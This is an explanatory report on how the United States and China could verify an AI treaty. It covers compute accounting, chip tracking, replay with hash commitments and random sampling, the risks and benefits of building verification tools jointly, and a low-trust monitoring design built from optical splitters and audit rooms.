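# Building AI verification tools with a rival: benefits, leaks and hidden backdoors

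## What verifying an AI agreement involves

Verifying an AI agreement means finding out whether a state that has promised to limit its development or use of artificial intelligence is keeping that promise. No such treaty binds the United States and China, but researchers have drafted several. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the two countries that would limit the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous AI research. The draft, written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, makes verification central because the parties do not trust each other. Enforcing such an agreement would take equipment and software that engineers mostly have not built yet. The two rivals therefore have to decide, before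 any treaty, whether to build those tools together, build them so that neither has to trust the other's devices, or work separately.

### Why rivals want proof first

A state that obeys a cap on training gives something up, and a rival that only pretends to obey benefits from that restraint. The University of Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) therefore ties an agreement's political prospects to its verifiability, meaning how well each state can tell whether the others comply.

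Washington and Beijing have little trust in each other. Kimmel, a former US diplomat, writes in *How Trump and Xi can do AI safety* that Washington is unsure of China's aims, while Chinese state media have accused the United States of conflating AI safety with a geopolitical blockade. Dong, writing from Tsinghua University in Beijing, describes the same deadlock in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*. China sees an evaluation system built on American companies' closed models as inseparable from those companies' interests, while the United States finds little reassurance in a safety pledge, however sincere, that no outsider can check. Dong thinks the usual advice to rebuild trust before cooperating gets the order wrong, because Cold War arms control went ahead without trust, relying on seismic monitoring, satellite images and on-site inspections.

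A seismograph can register a nuclear test from another country, but a cluster (a large group of linked AI chips) training a forbidden model looks from outside much like one serving customers or simulating the climate. A verifier therefore usually needs some access to the machines or to records of what they did.

### Provers, verifiers and checkable claims

A verification mechanism is a technical procedure that lets one party check another's claim about an AI system, its training or its hardware. The party being checked is the prover, and the party doing the checking is the verifier. In a treaty between equals, each state would be both. The prover has secrets to protect, including its training data, its customers' traffic and its models' weights, which are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. A verifier with complete access could check almost anything, but no state is likely to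 grant that, so much of the engineering in this field aims to verify claims with less access.

A promise not to build dangerous AI is too vague for any instrument to test, so proposals break it down into narrower claims. One is that a given cluster ran only inference, using finished models to answer queries rather than training new ones. Another is that the model now in service is the one that passed a safety test. A third is that a training run used no more than a stated amount of compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the single arithmetic steps of a computation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey from the University of Chester, adds the claim that a prohibited dataset was not used in training.

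Compute gets most of the attention because, as Ansari explains, large training runs need buildings and a great deal of electricity, which can be detected, governments can restrict access to the chips, and the operations can be counted. The European Union's AI Act already presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk. Yet Ansari found that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom had all relied on developers' self-reported figures, with no independent technical way to check them. Even an accurate figure can mislead, because a developer can stay under a threshold by fine-tuning an existing model, transferring abilities from a larger model to a smaller one, enlarging a model after its initial training, or spending the extra compute when the model is in use.

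### The families of mechanism

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reviews eight proposals for international agreements and sorts their measures by purpose. Some prevent chips in monitored facilities from being used to break the rules, some bring newly made chips into those facilities, and some search for undeclared chips. The individual techniques fall into a few groups.

Chip tracking starts at the factory. TSMC of Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines. With so few producers, a registry could assign every AI chip an ID when it is made and track it to the building where it will run. The chip can help confirm its location by answering a cryptographic challenge from a trusted server, which times the reply. Since no signal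 travels faster than light, the delay sets an upper limit on the chip's distance from the server. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than a million dollars over several years. Inspectors can then visit the sites, on a schedule or by surprise, and compare what they find with the registry.

A second group of measures monitors what the chips do in the data center. Cloud companies already record chip-hours, power draw and network use for billing. Software trained on such signals has recognized AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures, but only where the operator had no reason to disguise the work. Ansari found no systematic test against an operator who had such a reason. Other proposals add tamper-proof cameras, devices that copy the traffic on network cables, and counters inside the chip that tally its operations.

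Replay means running a recorded computation again to see whether it gives the claimed output. The prover logs its work, and the verifier has parts of the log recomputed and compares the results. Replay methods have reached the pilot stage. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by the hardware firm Amodo, describes the firm's own recomputation system on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. It also describes a testbed at the startup Lucid Computing, where researchers try to defeat verification mechanisms on servers with older H100 chips.

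Cryptographic proof would let the verifier check the work without seeing it. A trusted execution environment is a sealed-off region of a processor that can sign a statement about the code it ran, and the machine's owner should not be able to forge the signature. In a more ambitious design, a separate "guarantee processor" in a tamper-proof enclosure sits between the AI chip and the outside world and keeps verifiable records of everything that passes through. Such technology has a mixed record. Ansari recounts how researchers repeatedly broke Intel's version of the sealed region through side channels (information that leaks through timing or power use) and induced faults. A zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a computation was done correctly without revealing its inputs, relies on mathematics instead of a sealed chip, but it remains too inefficient for training runs of this size.

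All of this applies to chips the verifier knows about. To find other chips, states would fall back on satellites, intercepted communications, financial records, interviews and whistleblowers. Koopmanschap and Barten's figures on how much this can find come from Epoch AI, a research group that catalogs data centers from public sources. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner, but the facilities it had identified housed only 15% of the total. It was looking only for large sites, so a determined intelligence service would do better. Satellites reliably detect facilities above about 10 megawatts, enough to power some 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones.

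### What could be deployed now

Ansari rated 20 hardware-level mechanisms on a four-step scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". The table regroups most of those ratings by family, including a row for measures that both check and enforce a limit. Ansari did not rate intelligence from human sources or whistleblowing.

| Family | Deployable now | Near-term engineering | Needs research, or speculative |
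|---|---|---|---|
| Chip tracking and inspection | On-site inspection; analysis of trade data | Chip registries; location checks in software | Location checks in tamper-resistant hardware |
| Monitoring in the data center | Cloud usage records; coarse power monitoring; recognition of training by a cooperative operator | Recognition of training despite attempts at evasion | Operation counters on the chip |
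| Replay and cryptographic proof | None | Extensions of the attestation that cloud providers already sell | Proof of training by replay; sealed environments that resist a state; guarantee processors |
| Enforcement | Export controls; denial of cloud access | Limits on cluster size through outside infrastructure | Off-switches in the chip; training runs that start only with several governments' signatures |

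Most verification methods that work today rely on observation from a distance or on administrators, while the mechanisms a treaty would need most are the least mature. For hardware on the chip, Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop it, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to be in use. This delay matters because chip tracking depends on the present concentration of manufacturing, which may not last. Ansari also argues that the equipment need only reveal tampering afterward, as in nuclear inspections, rather than be impossible to break into.

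Koopmanschap and Barten judge that currently proposed measures can control chips inside monitored facilities, but they rely on cutting the power as a last resort. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first, because as the compute needed for a violation shrinks, it can fit in smaller facilities that blend in with ordinary buildings. Inspectors can already confirm that chips are switched off. Confirming that a running cluster does only permitted work, without learning the owner's secrets, requires tools that Ansari classifies as still needing research. Koopmanschap and Barten also leave legal, commercial and sovereignty objections out of their analysis, and a state asked to shut down a profitable data center because the evidence is unclear would surely raise all three. Better tools matter mainly because they make shutdown unnecessary, and the rivals would have to decide whether to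 build those tools together.

### Hash commitments and random sampling

Nobody can afford to replay everything a large cluster does. The standard answer combines two old ideas from cryptography and statistics.

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. Anyone with the file can compute it, but it does not reveal the contents, and in practice nobody can make a second file with the same hash. A prover that hands over the hash of a record today therefore cannot swap in a cleaner version next month. Ansari describes a scheme by the researcher Yonadav Shavit that applies this to training. During the run, software on the chip periodically saves a snapshot of the weights, computes its hash and sends the hash to a server that the verifier trusts. Later, the verifier picks some stretches of the run at random. The prover produces the snapshot at the start of each stretch and the data used in it. A checker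 confirms that these match the hashes, then repeats the training steps to see whether they lead to the next snapshot. The verifier must pick the stretches after the hashes are sent, because a prover who knew the selection in advance could train honestly in those stretches and cheat in the others.

Suppose a share f of the work breaks the rules. One random check misses the violation with probability 1 − f, and n independent checks all miss it with probability (1 − f)^n. If f is 1%, the probability that 300 checks all miss it is 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. So if 300 checks find nothing, the verifier can say with 95% confidence that less than about 1% of the work broke the rules, meaning that a larger share would have escaped all 300 checks less than 5% of the time. For small shares, this level of confidence requires about 3/f checks, or about 3,000 for a share of 0.1%. If 5% of the work breaks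 the rules, the chance that 300 checks all miss it is only about one in five million.

The method is attractive because the number of checks does not depend on the size of the cluster. However, the amount of computation in the 1% that may go unnoticed grows with the cluster. In a cluster of 100,000 H100s, 1% of a year's work is what 1,000 chips do in a year. If each sustains about 4 × 10^14 operations per second, a reasonable figure for training, they perform roughly 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is more than the EU's threshold. To have the same 95% chance of catching a forbidden run of 10^25 FLOP, the verifier would need nearly 400 checks on this cluster and nearly 4,000 on one ten times as large.

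The formula covers only work that the prover has logged, so it doesn't help with undeclared chips. It also holds only if the machines and people who replay the work report every mismatch they find. If someone has rigged the replay to pass certain violations, more checks won't catch them. Shavit proposed that the prover and verifier agree on a neutral cluster that both trust to run the checks. The choice of who would design and supply that cluster is as much political as technical.

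### Cooperation, coordination and collaboration

Cooperation covers any arrangement in which rivals help each other toward verification, even if they only exchange papers. Coordination means that each side builds and owns its tools, but the two sides align their requirements, tests or timetables so that the tools can serve one agreement. Collaboration is joint work on the same tool, with shared designs, code or hardware. Two states would probably have to collaborate to build a single replay cluster that both accept, but they would need at most coordination if each built its own cluster and relied only on that one.

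Someone can sabotage a verification mechanism by planting a verification backdoor, a flaw that lets a party who knows of it appear compliant while cheating. Joint work gives a rival's engineers more chances to plant a backdoor and one's own engineers more chances to notice it.

### Where the US-China talks stand

The US and Chinese governments held a dialogue on AI in May 2024, then had no direct engagement on AI safety until May 2026, when Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing to set up an intergovernmental dialogue, according to aisafetychina's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. A Chinese commerce ministry spokesperson quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) said a first exchange took place in September, as part of the two countries' trade consultations.

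Xi then made a state visit to Washington. On September 26, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced two results: a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and a communication channel for AI-related incidents. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said they would take place by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

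Both sides have indicated what the November round was for. In a speech on November 10, summarized in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of sharing methods for testing advanced models and of a direct line for alerts about serious incidents. On the Chinese side, 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian)'s commentary *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, which draws on conversations with people close to the negotiations, expected the two governments to discuss a common grading of AI risks, rules for reporting incidents and a wider role for other countries. It called for reporting deadlines and consequences for a government that fails to report. That comes closer to an enforceable duty than anything in the official statements, but the commentary proposes no way to detect an incident that a government does not report. A week after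 Bessent's speech, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that the governments had not made public who would staff the direct line or how they would respond to an alert.

It is unclear whether the November round took place. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, where Xi called for closer coordination against the security risks of AI and said that it must always remain under human control, according to the Chinese readout, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026). Neither the readout nor Bessent's account of the trip, given the next day and reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), mentions a separate session of the dialogue. In a November 24 Caixin opinion piece on what the dialogue should take up next,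 *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri still described the round as scheduled for November.

None of these statements provides for verification. The incident channel carries only what the sending government chooses to report, and exchanging testing methods does not oblige either government to submit to a test. Bessent presented one firmer commitment from Shenzhen, that no major military operation should start without human involvement. However, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) pointed out that neither side had explained how the pledge would work. Xi and Joe Biden similarly affirmed in 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but that was not a formal agreement either, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. Trump and Xi meet again in mid-December at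 the G20 summit in Miami, where the business left over from Shenzhen is tariff cuts and the trade truce.

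## The case for building the tools jointly and in the open

The official talks have produced no way to check whether a country keeps its promises, so researchers have taken on the groundwork. Some of them want American and Chinese engineers to design verification mechanisms together through open development, which means publishing the designs, the code and the reasons for design choices so that anyone can examine them. Their argument starts from the rivals' distrust of each other, which gives each state little reason to stake its security on a device that the other built out of its sight.

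### Which joint work is risky

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) makes the most careful version of the case. Its 22 authors, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, all work at Western institutions. They point out that rivals have cooperated on strategic technology before when it suited both. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for the locks that prevent unauthorized detonation of a nuclear weapon. Both countries gained from fewer accidents, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets. On this view, the danger of cooperating depends on exactly what the parties work on. The usual safeguards, such as sanctions lists and checks on a partner's military ties, are rarely that technically specific.

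Bucknall and colleagues therefore weigh four risks:

- Joint safety research could advance the frontier of AI capabilities for everyone, including dangerous capabilities. Such a side effect is a capability externality. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that can make a model both safer and better at its tasks.
- It could produce a differential advance, a gain that helps one rival more than the other.
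- It could expose sensitive information about other strategic technology, such as the weak points of a country's digital infrastructure.
- It could give a partner an opportunity to do harm, for instance by planting a backdoor or misusing shared resources.

They apply these to four areas of work: verification mechanisms, protocols (written procedures and best practices, such as standards for reporting incidents), infrastructure (shared hardware and software for safety research) and evaluations (tests of what a model can do and how safe it is). The table summarizes their assessments.

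| Risk | Verification | Protocols | Infrastructure | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advances the frontier | Unlikely if the tool only confirms a stated fact; some formal methods could reveal new properties of a system | Minimal, since protocols codify known techniques | Possible, because the tools have many uses, but they may add little to what exists | Unlikely directly, though developers may chase a high score |
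| Advances a rival more | Avoidable if the claims cover only what all parties already know | Minimal where knowledge is shared | Possible, but partners could probably detect it on a shared system | Real, because methods for drawing out a model's best performance also improve it |
| Exposes secrets | Real for work on chips and for site inspections | Low if the parties avoid sensitive topics | Real where shared systems build on national ones | High for tests of cyberattack skills, low for tests of bias |
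| Opens a way to do harm | Verification backdoors | No direct way, but a state can bend a standard to its advantage | Backdoors and misuse of shared computing power | Low for shared test questions, higher for joint testing of models |

Bucknall and colleagues judge verification and protocols to be less challenging than infrastructure and evaluations. This makes sense for protocols, which mostly record what everyone already knows. Verification looks riskier, with real risks of leaked secrets and sabotage, but it seems to be among the easier areas because each risk has a plausible remedy.

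A verification tool usually confirms something the prover has already stated, such as the compute used in a training run, which doesn't teach either side how to build a better model. The parties can also agree beforehand on what the tool may reveal. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to the Open Skies Treaty, whose members may fly over one another's territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. Engineers could protect chip secrets by building monitoring devices that don't require detailed knowledge of the chip. The proposed remedy for backdoors is open development with large bug bounties, which reward outsiders who find and report flaws.

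The ranking is a judgment rather than a measurement, and it holds only if those remedies work. Bucknall and colleagues say that hiding a backdoor would be much harder in some mechanisms than in others, and they do not test whether bounties would catch one. They also do not present their four risks as a complete list or advise rivals to avoid the two harder areas.

### Trust on both sides

Even if joint work is tolerably safe, it still has to be worth doing. Bucknall and colleagues discuss its benefits for verification in a single paragraph, which relies on three premises. First, states will use a verification mechanism only if both sides trust it. Second, trust is easier to build in at the design stage than to add later, so cooperation should begin "as far down this stack as possible", where the stack is the layers of hardware, software and procedure on which a check depends. Third, joint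 work makes the tools fit both sides' existing equipment.

The premise about trust seems almost self-evident, because either side can reject a verification device and each has a different reason to distrust it. The prover worries that the device will leak secrets, and the verifier worries that it will pass work that breaks the rules.

Yet some Cold War treaties could be verified without shared equipment. Under the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, each party used its own satellites and other remote sensors and agreed not to interfere with the other's. Scher and colleagues borrow that language for their draft AI agreement, in which the United States and China each run an independent verification effort, so neither has to trust the other's instruments. But satellites cannot show what a data center's chips compute, and under the same draft the coalition's technical body would pass all its information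 to both governments, so their independent efforts would still draw on a common source.

Independence is hardest to keep when a check needs secrets from both sides. Suppose the verifier has a confidential test for dangerous abilities, and the prover will not hand over its model's weights. The prover can study the test and learn how to pass if it runs on the prover's machines, but the verifier can copy the weights if it runs on the verifier's. *Verification for International AI Governance* proposes running such tests in a data center under neutral control that both states help to build, inspect and secure.

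Equipment that both sides have inspected first produces hash commitments in the prover's cluster. The prover later sends the underlying data, encrypted, to the neutral site, and the verifier sends its tests. Machines there confirm that the data matches the hashes, then run the tests in sealed regions of their processors, using code that both sides have reviewed. The two states learn the result, and the machines delete the sensitive data. In normal operation, nothing enters or leaves the building unless both states agree, and each might reserve the right to wipe every memory device on the site. A neutral country would probably be the best host. Larger versions could also run the states' own AI work, so that a state that quit the agreement would risk losing the chips it had placed there.

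The Oxford researchers think builders could plausibly start on a neutral data center now. But they say that nobody has publicly solved the security problems of such a site, and that letting two rivals inspect it makes those problems worse. A camera or power sensor that reassures one side could also leak the other's information. The researchers call the data center's feasibility a major crux for the whole field, and they do not know how long it would take to build.

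Some researchers are trying to do without the shared device. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) addresses how to record everything that enters and leaves a cluster without a processor that both sides must trust. Someone still has to run the checks on what the fingerprints cover. Even so, the premise needs narrowing, since both sides have to trust the result but a device they both accept as honest is only one way to achieve that.

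### Trust from the design stage

If one side builds a tool that uses advanced chips, the other has no known way to inspect it fully. A leading chip has tens of billions of transistors spread over dozens of layers, and *Verification for International AI Governance* reports that no known technique can image them all without destroying the chip. An inspector could destroy a few samples to examine them, but has no way to prove that the remaining chips are identical. Taking turns to inspect a device does not help either. Whatever the order, each state can suspect the other of altering the device while examining it behind closed doors.

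These facts support the premise less than they seem to. Taking turns is unnecessary if engineers from both states test the device side by side, which requires a joint laboratory but not a joint design. The imaging problem applies to chips above a certain complexity. Inspectors can reliably image simple chips with a single layer and much larger features, and many verification tasks, such as reading a sensor or passing on data, do not need the newest chips. If a device uses only simple chips, one side could design it and the other could still check it.

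Another option is to start from an existing design. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider this for the guarantee processor (the separate record-keeping chip) and its enclosure. They expect an international body to begin with a stopgap standard built from existing technology, and then to look for a permanent one.

Aarne and Petrie consider commercial security chips poor candidates. Manufacturers design them to resist weaker attackers than a hostile state, rush them to market, and sell them to buyers who cannot judge how secure the chips are. The security features are also often tied to the manufacturer's other proprietary systems, so that a competitor could not easily copy them alone. Aarne and Petrie see more promise in three open-source projects. OpenTitan is a design for a security chip that checks whether a machine's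 startup code is genuine, and Caliptra is a design for a similar component inside data center processors. seL4 is the core of an operating system, with a mathematical proof that its code does what its specification requires. Such projects usually have little money, but governments or philanthropists could easily fund them.

A published design can still contain a flaw that its designers planted and nobody can spot in the finished product. Aarne and Petrie mention the suspicion that the US National Security Agency weakened two American encryption standards this way. One response is an international review in which the designers justify each choice. A sufficiently suspicious state might still insist that both sides develop a new design from scratch.

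In such a joint design, engineers have to explain why each component or number they propose serves the system's agreed purpose better than the alternatives. If they can't, the rest of the team has a reason to suspect an ulterior motive. The team keeps looking until it finds an option that worries no major participant. Aarne and Petrie think this would make hidden backdoors much harder to plant. That seems right for choices that look arbitrary, but it is less clear for choices where several options are defensible. A saboteur could then recommend the flawed option for an honest-sounding reason, such as lower cost or less heat, and the written justification would read like any other.

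Aarne and Petrie think adapting existing work may be enough, without joint design, for software, firmware and the logical layout of a processor, because reviewers can check these after the fact, partly with mathematical proofs. They most want close collaboration on the enclosure, because physical protection against tampering is a less established science than cryptography, formal proofs are of little help, and existing products may not withstand attacks by a state. Even their fallback, in which each bloc supplies its own duplicate processor, needs physical protection that both sides trust for the mechanism that compares the two.

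Even a sound design could be altered during manufacturing. The Oxford researchers leave open whether a chipmaker could convince everyone that nobody had changed an open design without revealing its own production secrets. If not, the rivals might have to manufacture the chips together on older equipment. So the premise about early trust holds best for enclosures and for chips too complex to inspect, and in those cases it implies cooperation in production as well as design.

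### Fit with both sides' hardware

A mechanism that works only on Nvidia chips would be of little use in a data center full of Huawei chips. Bucknall and colleagues hope cooperation would produce tools that each side can add to its existing technology with minimal changes. For features inside the AI chip, that could require the participation of established chipmakers such as Nvidia and Huawei, according to *Verification for International AI Governance*.

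But tools can be compatible without a joint engineering team. Two manufacturers can make plugs and sockets that fit if they work from the same published specification. Bucknall and colleagues themselves note, when discussing protocols, that countries developed common cryptographic standards through bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization while keeping their own secure implementations. This kind of coordination, without collaboration, would give the rivals common file formats, test procedures and a shared definition of a passing result.

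An analyst at the Carnegie Endowment (2026) recommends something similar for US-China relations in general, called "AI safety in parallel". The analyst thinks binding, enforceable agreements are probably out of reach for now, but that each country can make progress separately. The advice is about AI safety as a whole. The two countries would have to work together on a shared replay cluster or neutral data center, but working separately could be enough for many simpler tools.

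Devices outside the AI chip weaken the premise further. Equipment that monitors network cables requires less information about the processors at either end, and the Oxford researchers estimate that engineers might design and deploy it in as little as several months of focused effort, whereas new features inside the chip would take years. Compatibility therefore offers the least support of the three premises for building the tools together. It does support agreeing on the specifications early, since changing them after each side has filled its data centers would be expensive.

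### Why in the open

Rivals could collaborate in secret, but publishing the work adds reviewers who work for neither government. A state that distrusts its partner has reason to want those reviewers, because its own engineers may not notice everything the partner's engineers do. Publication also lets countries outside the project judge the tool before they rely on it.

*Verification for International AI Governance* suggests simple rules for attracting such reviewers. Only the first person to report a flaw would receive a bounty, to encourage quick reporting, and the bounties would rise with each consolidated version of the design. A later section considers whether there is evidence that bounties find flaws planted on purpose, as opposed to ordinary mistakes.

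Even the Oxford researchers, who support openness, want the details of at least some tests to stay secret, because a developer who has seen the questions can prepare a model for them. They want the verification infrastructure to be transparent and some tests to be public, partly to help check whether a secret test measures what its owner claims. In practice, each state would write part of its test suite alone and run it on machines whose design is public.

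The objection to publishing the design itself is that cheats can read it too. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), which proposes verification methods of its own, warns that such research could serve as a guide for evaders. The warning applies to methods that depend on surprise, such as intelligence work to find hidden data centers, but nobody needs to develop those jointly. It applies less to a device that the two rivals design together, because the most likely cheat is one of the two states, which would know the design anyway. Secrecy would mostly keep out third parties, including outside experts who might find flaws in the design.

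### Support for joint work and its unmeasured benefits

Researchers from the US and China already discuss and write about verification together. At an unofficial dialogue in Venice in 2024, Western and Chinese scientists identified verification as a possible area of cooperation. In March 2026, researchers from the US-based Safe AI Forum met Chinese scholars at Fudan University to compare how their countries regulate frontier AI, according to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*.

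The latest result is a report that the Forum published on November 24, with American, Chinese and other authors. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines how to turn broad governance goals into concrete claims that someone can check, and discusses oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based approaches to checking them. The labels suggest inspection by people, technical evidence about a computation, and equipment built into computing facilities. Shih and colleagues regard the approaches as complementary, so a treaty could combine them. They also consider how to advance "mutually trusted R&D" on verification mechanisms, which is close to what Bucknall and colleagues had in mind. Saad Siddiqui and Sören Mindermann worked on both papers, which helps explain the similarity, but only the newer one has Chinese co-authors. Shih and colleagues caution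 that the mechanisms differ in maturity, and that finding arrangements both countries accept will take more research, testing and involvement from public authorities and industry.

The Washington think tank IFP recommends that the US government use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures, and that countries with national AI institutes collaborate on the technical capacity for verification. Dong, writing from Beijing, urges scientists in China, the United States and elsewhere to treat verifiable safety as a shared scientific project, with independent checks that do not expose model weights or trade secrets. Dong adds that verification cannot remove politics from technology, because someone still has to decide where to set the red lines and whose test data to use. None of these recommendations commits a government to letting a rival's engineers into a laboratory.

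The case still lacks an estimate of how large the benefit would be. Bucknall and colleagues say they did not investigate the specific benefits of cooperation in any of their four areas, and they leave that to future work. They do not estimate how much more likely a government would be to accept a tool because its own engineers helped design it, or how much time a joint project would lose to negotiation. One of their precedents suggests that the loss could be large. ITER, the experimental fusion reactor they cite as an example of rivals sharing costs, was nine years behind schedule when they wrote, and they noted that private startups were on course to overtake it.

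## The case for tools that need no shared trust

Rivals could take years to negotiate a joint design, and they would still have to manufacture the device without either side altering it. Some researchers would rather give up on a mutually trusted device, meaning a single device that both sides rely on. They would instead combine unilaterally trusted devices, each relied on only by the side that supplied it, so that each side can check what the other's equipment does. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working draft by Naci Cankaya from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the fullest plan. A popular retelling calls the design the "Glass Perimeter" because the boundary between the two sides is made of glass.

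### Giving up on a shared chip

Cankaya advises the field to put far less effort into processors that two rival states could both trust. One reason is that sabotage can leave almost no trace. Researchers have tampered with a chip by changing only its dopants, the impurities that give silicon its electrical properties. Because they added no components and didn't change the layout, even an electron microscope probably wouldn't reveal the tampering. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, whose lead author is Cankaya, cites a survey by Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026), which found that no single check on a chip's design or manufacture gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary.

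Equipment around the chip raises the same problem. A device that reads an optical fiber needs a signal processor to turn light into bits, and securing such processors takes years even when a government only has to satisfy its own security agencies. Nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

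Cankaya also wants a tool that engineers could add to existing data centers in weeks or months, using parts already on the market. A new trusted chip could not meet that schedule. The target cost is under 10% of the price of the monitored hardware, and ideally under 1%.

The plan still requires some shared trust. Both sides have to accept the glass splitters, the one-way links and the enclosures, as well as the guards and cameras around them. But these parts contain no programmable logic, so they are much easier to inspect than a processor.

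### One request, from the wire to the verdict

Suppose someone asks a chatbot in a Chinese data center to summarize a contract. China is the prover and the United States is the verifier. The chatbot runs on perhaps a few hundred chips inside a closed perimeter, and every data link crossing the perimeter passes through monitoring equipment.

A passive optical splitter at the boundary copies the traffic. In the simplest type, the manufacturer fuses the glass cores of two fibers so that some of the light crosses from one to the other. Inspectors from both countries can examine a splitter under a microscope or take one to a laboratory at short notice. This protects the verifier against a prover editing the traffic before anyone records it.

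Network traffic also contains details unrelated to the contract, such as the arbitrary number that opens a connection, and either side could try to hide a message in them. In the design from *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, a device called an active warden overwrites these details with random numbers and releases the traffic on a fixed schedule. This protects the verifier from results smuggled out of the cluster. The two sides choose the random numbers jointly, to protect the prover from a warden that might use them to signal to the verifier. Each side's device picks a number and commits to it, then both reveal their numbers and combine them bit by bit, writing 1 where the bits differ and 0 where they match. If the prover picked 1011 and the verifier 0110, the result is 1101. The combined number is random as long as at least one side picks at random.

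The verifier's tap then hashes the traffic in fixed groups of packets. Its circuits run no software and do not interpret the contract or the summary. Only the hashes leave the building. Cankaya omits even timestamps, because their last digits could conceal information, so each side records when the hashes arrive. The prover keeps its customers' data and business secrets private, and the verifier gets a hash commitment that the prover cannot revise later.

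The prover doesn't have to assume that the tap is honest. Another splitter gives the prover a copy of everything the tap sends, and the prover checks the hashes by recomputing them from its own record of the traffic. The signal also passes through a relay that the prover controls, which converts the light to an electrical signal and back, removing anything the tap might have hidden in the light itself or in its timing. Because the prover could use the relay to alter the hashes, a further splitter sends a copy of the relay's output back to the verifier's device, which checks that the hashes are unchanged.

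The prover stores the traffic along with a manifest, a list of which hashes belong to which job. The verifier does not have to trust the manifest, because a later audit can test it.

Days or months later, the verifier picks some hashes at random, including the one for the contract summary. The random choice protects the verifier from a prover that keeps only certain records clean. By the sampling formula given earlier, a few hundred to a few thousand clean checks set a useful limit on cheating. The verifier's request arrives over a one-way link, with a laser at one end and a receiver with no light source at the other, which protects the prover from data leaking back through the link.

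The prover now enters the stored data into a sealed audit room on its own site. Cankaya recommends putting at least three small clusters in the room, with different hardware, software and suppliers. The prover trusts one, the verifier another, and a third party the last. Splitters give all three the same data. The contract never leaves the site, even in encrypted form, so the prover gives up less than it would to the neutral data center described earlier. The room still has to be far more leakproof than the rest of the site, because the verifier's programmable machines handle model weights and customer data there, and even a few leaked bits could matter. The room might hold only three racks, which would make it practical to guard this closely.

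Each cluster checks the data against the hashes and then replays the request on the declared model. Replaying at a useful speed requires powerful AI chips, which the verifier may have no way to trust. Cankaya proposes adding a small, simple computer that the verifier does trust. It gives the inputs to the fast chips but withholds the answer that the prover recorded, then compares the chips' result with that answer. This protects the verifier from a false match because a doctored chip cannot copy an answer it never received.

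Finally, software screens the confirmed job against the treaty, for instance by checking that the model is on an approved list. A signed verdict leaves the room only if the clusters agree, through the same kind of relay and splitters as the hashes. For the contract summary, the verdict might contain the hashes and a pass. The agreed format protects the prover by limiting the verdict to that information. Requiring the clusters to agree also protects the verifier, because the prover's machines can't produce a verdict alone. If the clusters disagree, nothing leaves and an investigation begins. A deliberate disagreement would still leak one bit to the verifier, so the two sides would have to agree on how many disagreements to tolerate.

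In the terms used earlier, this plan requires coordination but not collaboration. The rivals have to agree on how many packets go into each hash, what a verdict may contain and what happens after a fault, and their inspectors have to examine the same glass, but they never have to design a device together.

### Exact replay, and a possible substitute for the room

Replay works best when it reproduces the original output exactly. AI chips round their results, and the rounding depends on the order in which they add numbers, so two machines can run the same computation correctly and get slightly different answers. If the verifier tolerates small differences, the prover can hide some information in them. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* estimates that a prover could hide about 40 megabits per second this way in a cluster of 200,000 chips if, in the worst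 case, the cluster runs at full capacity and the prover controls every output. This is by far the largest gap the paper leaves open, and exact replay would push it toward zero.

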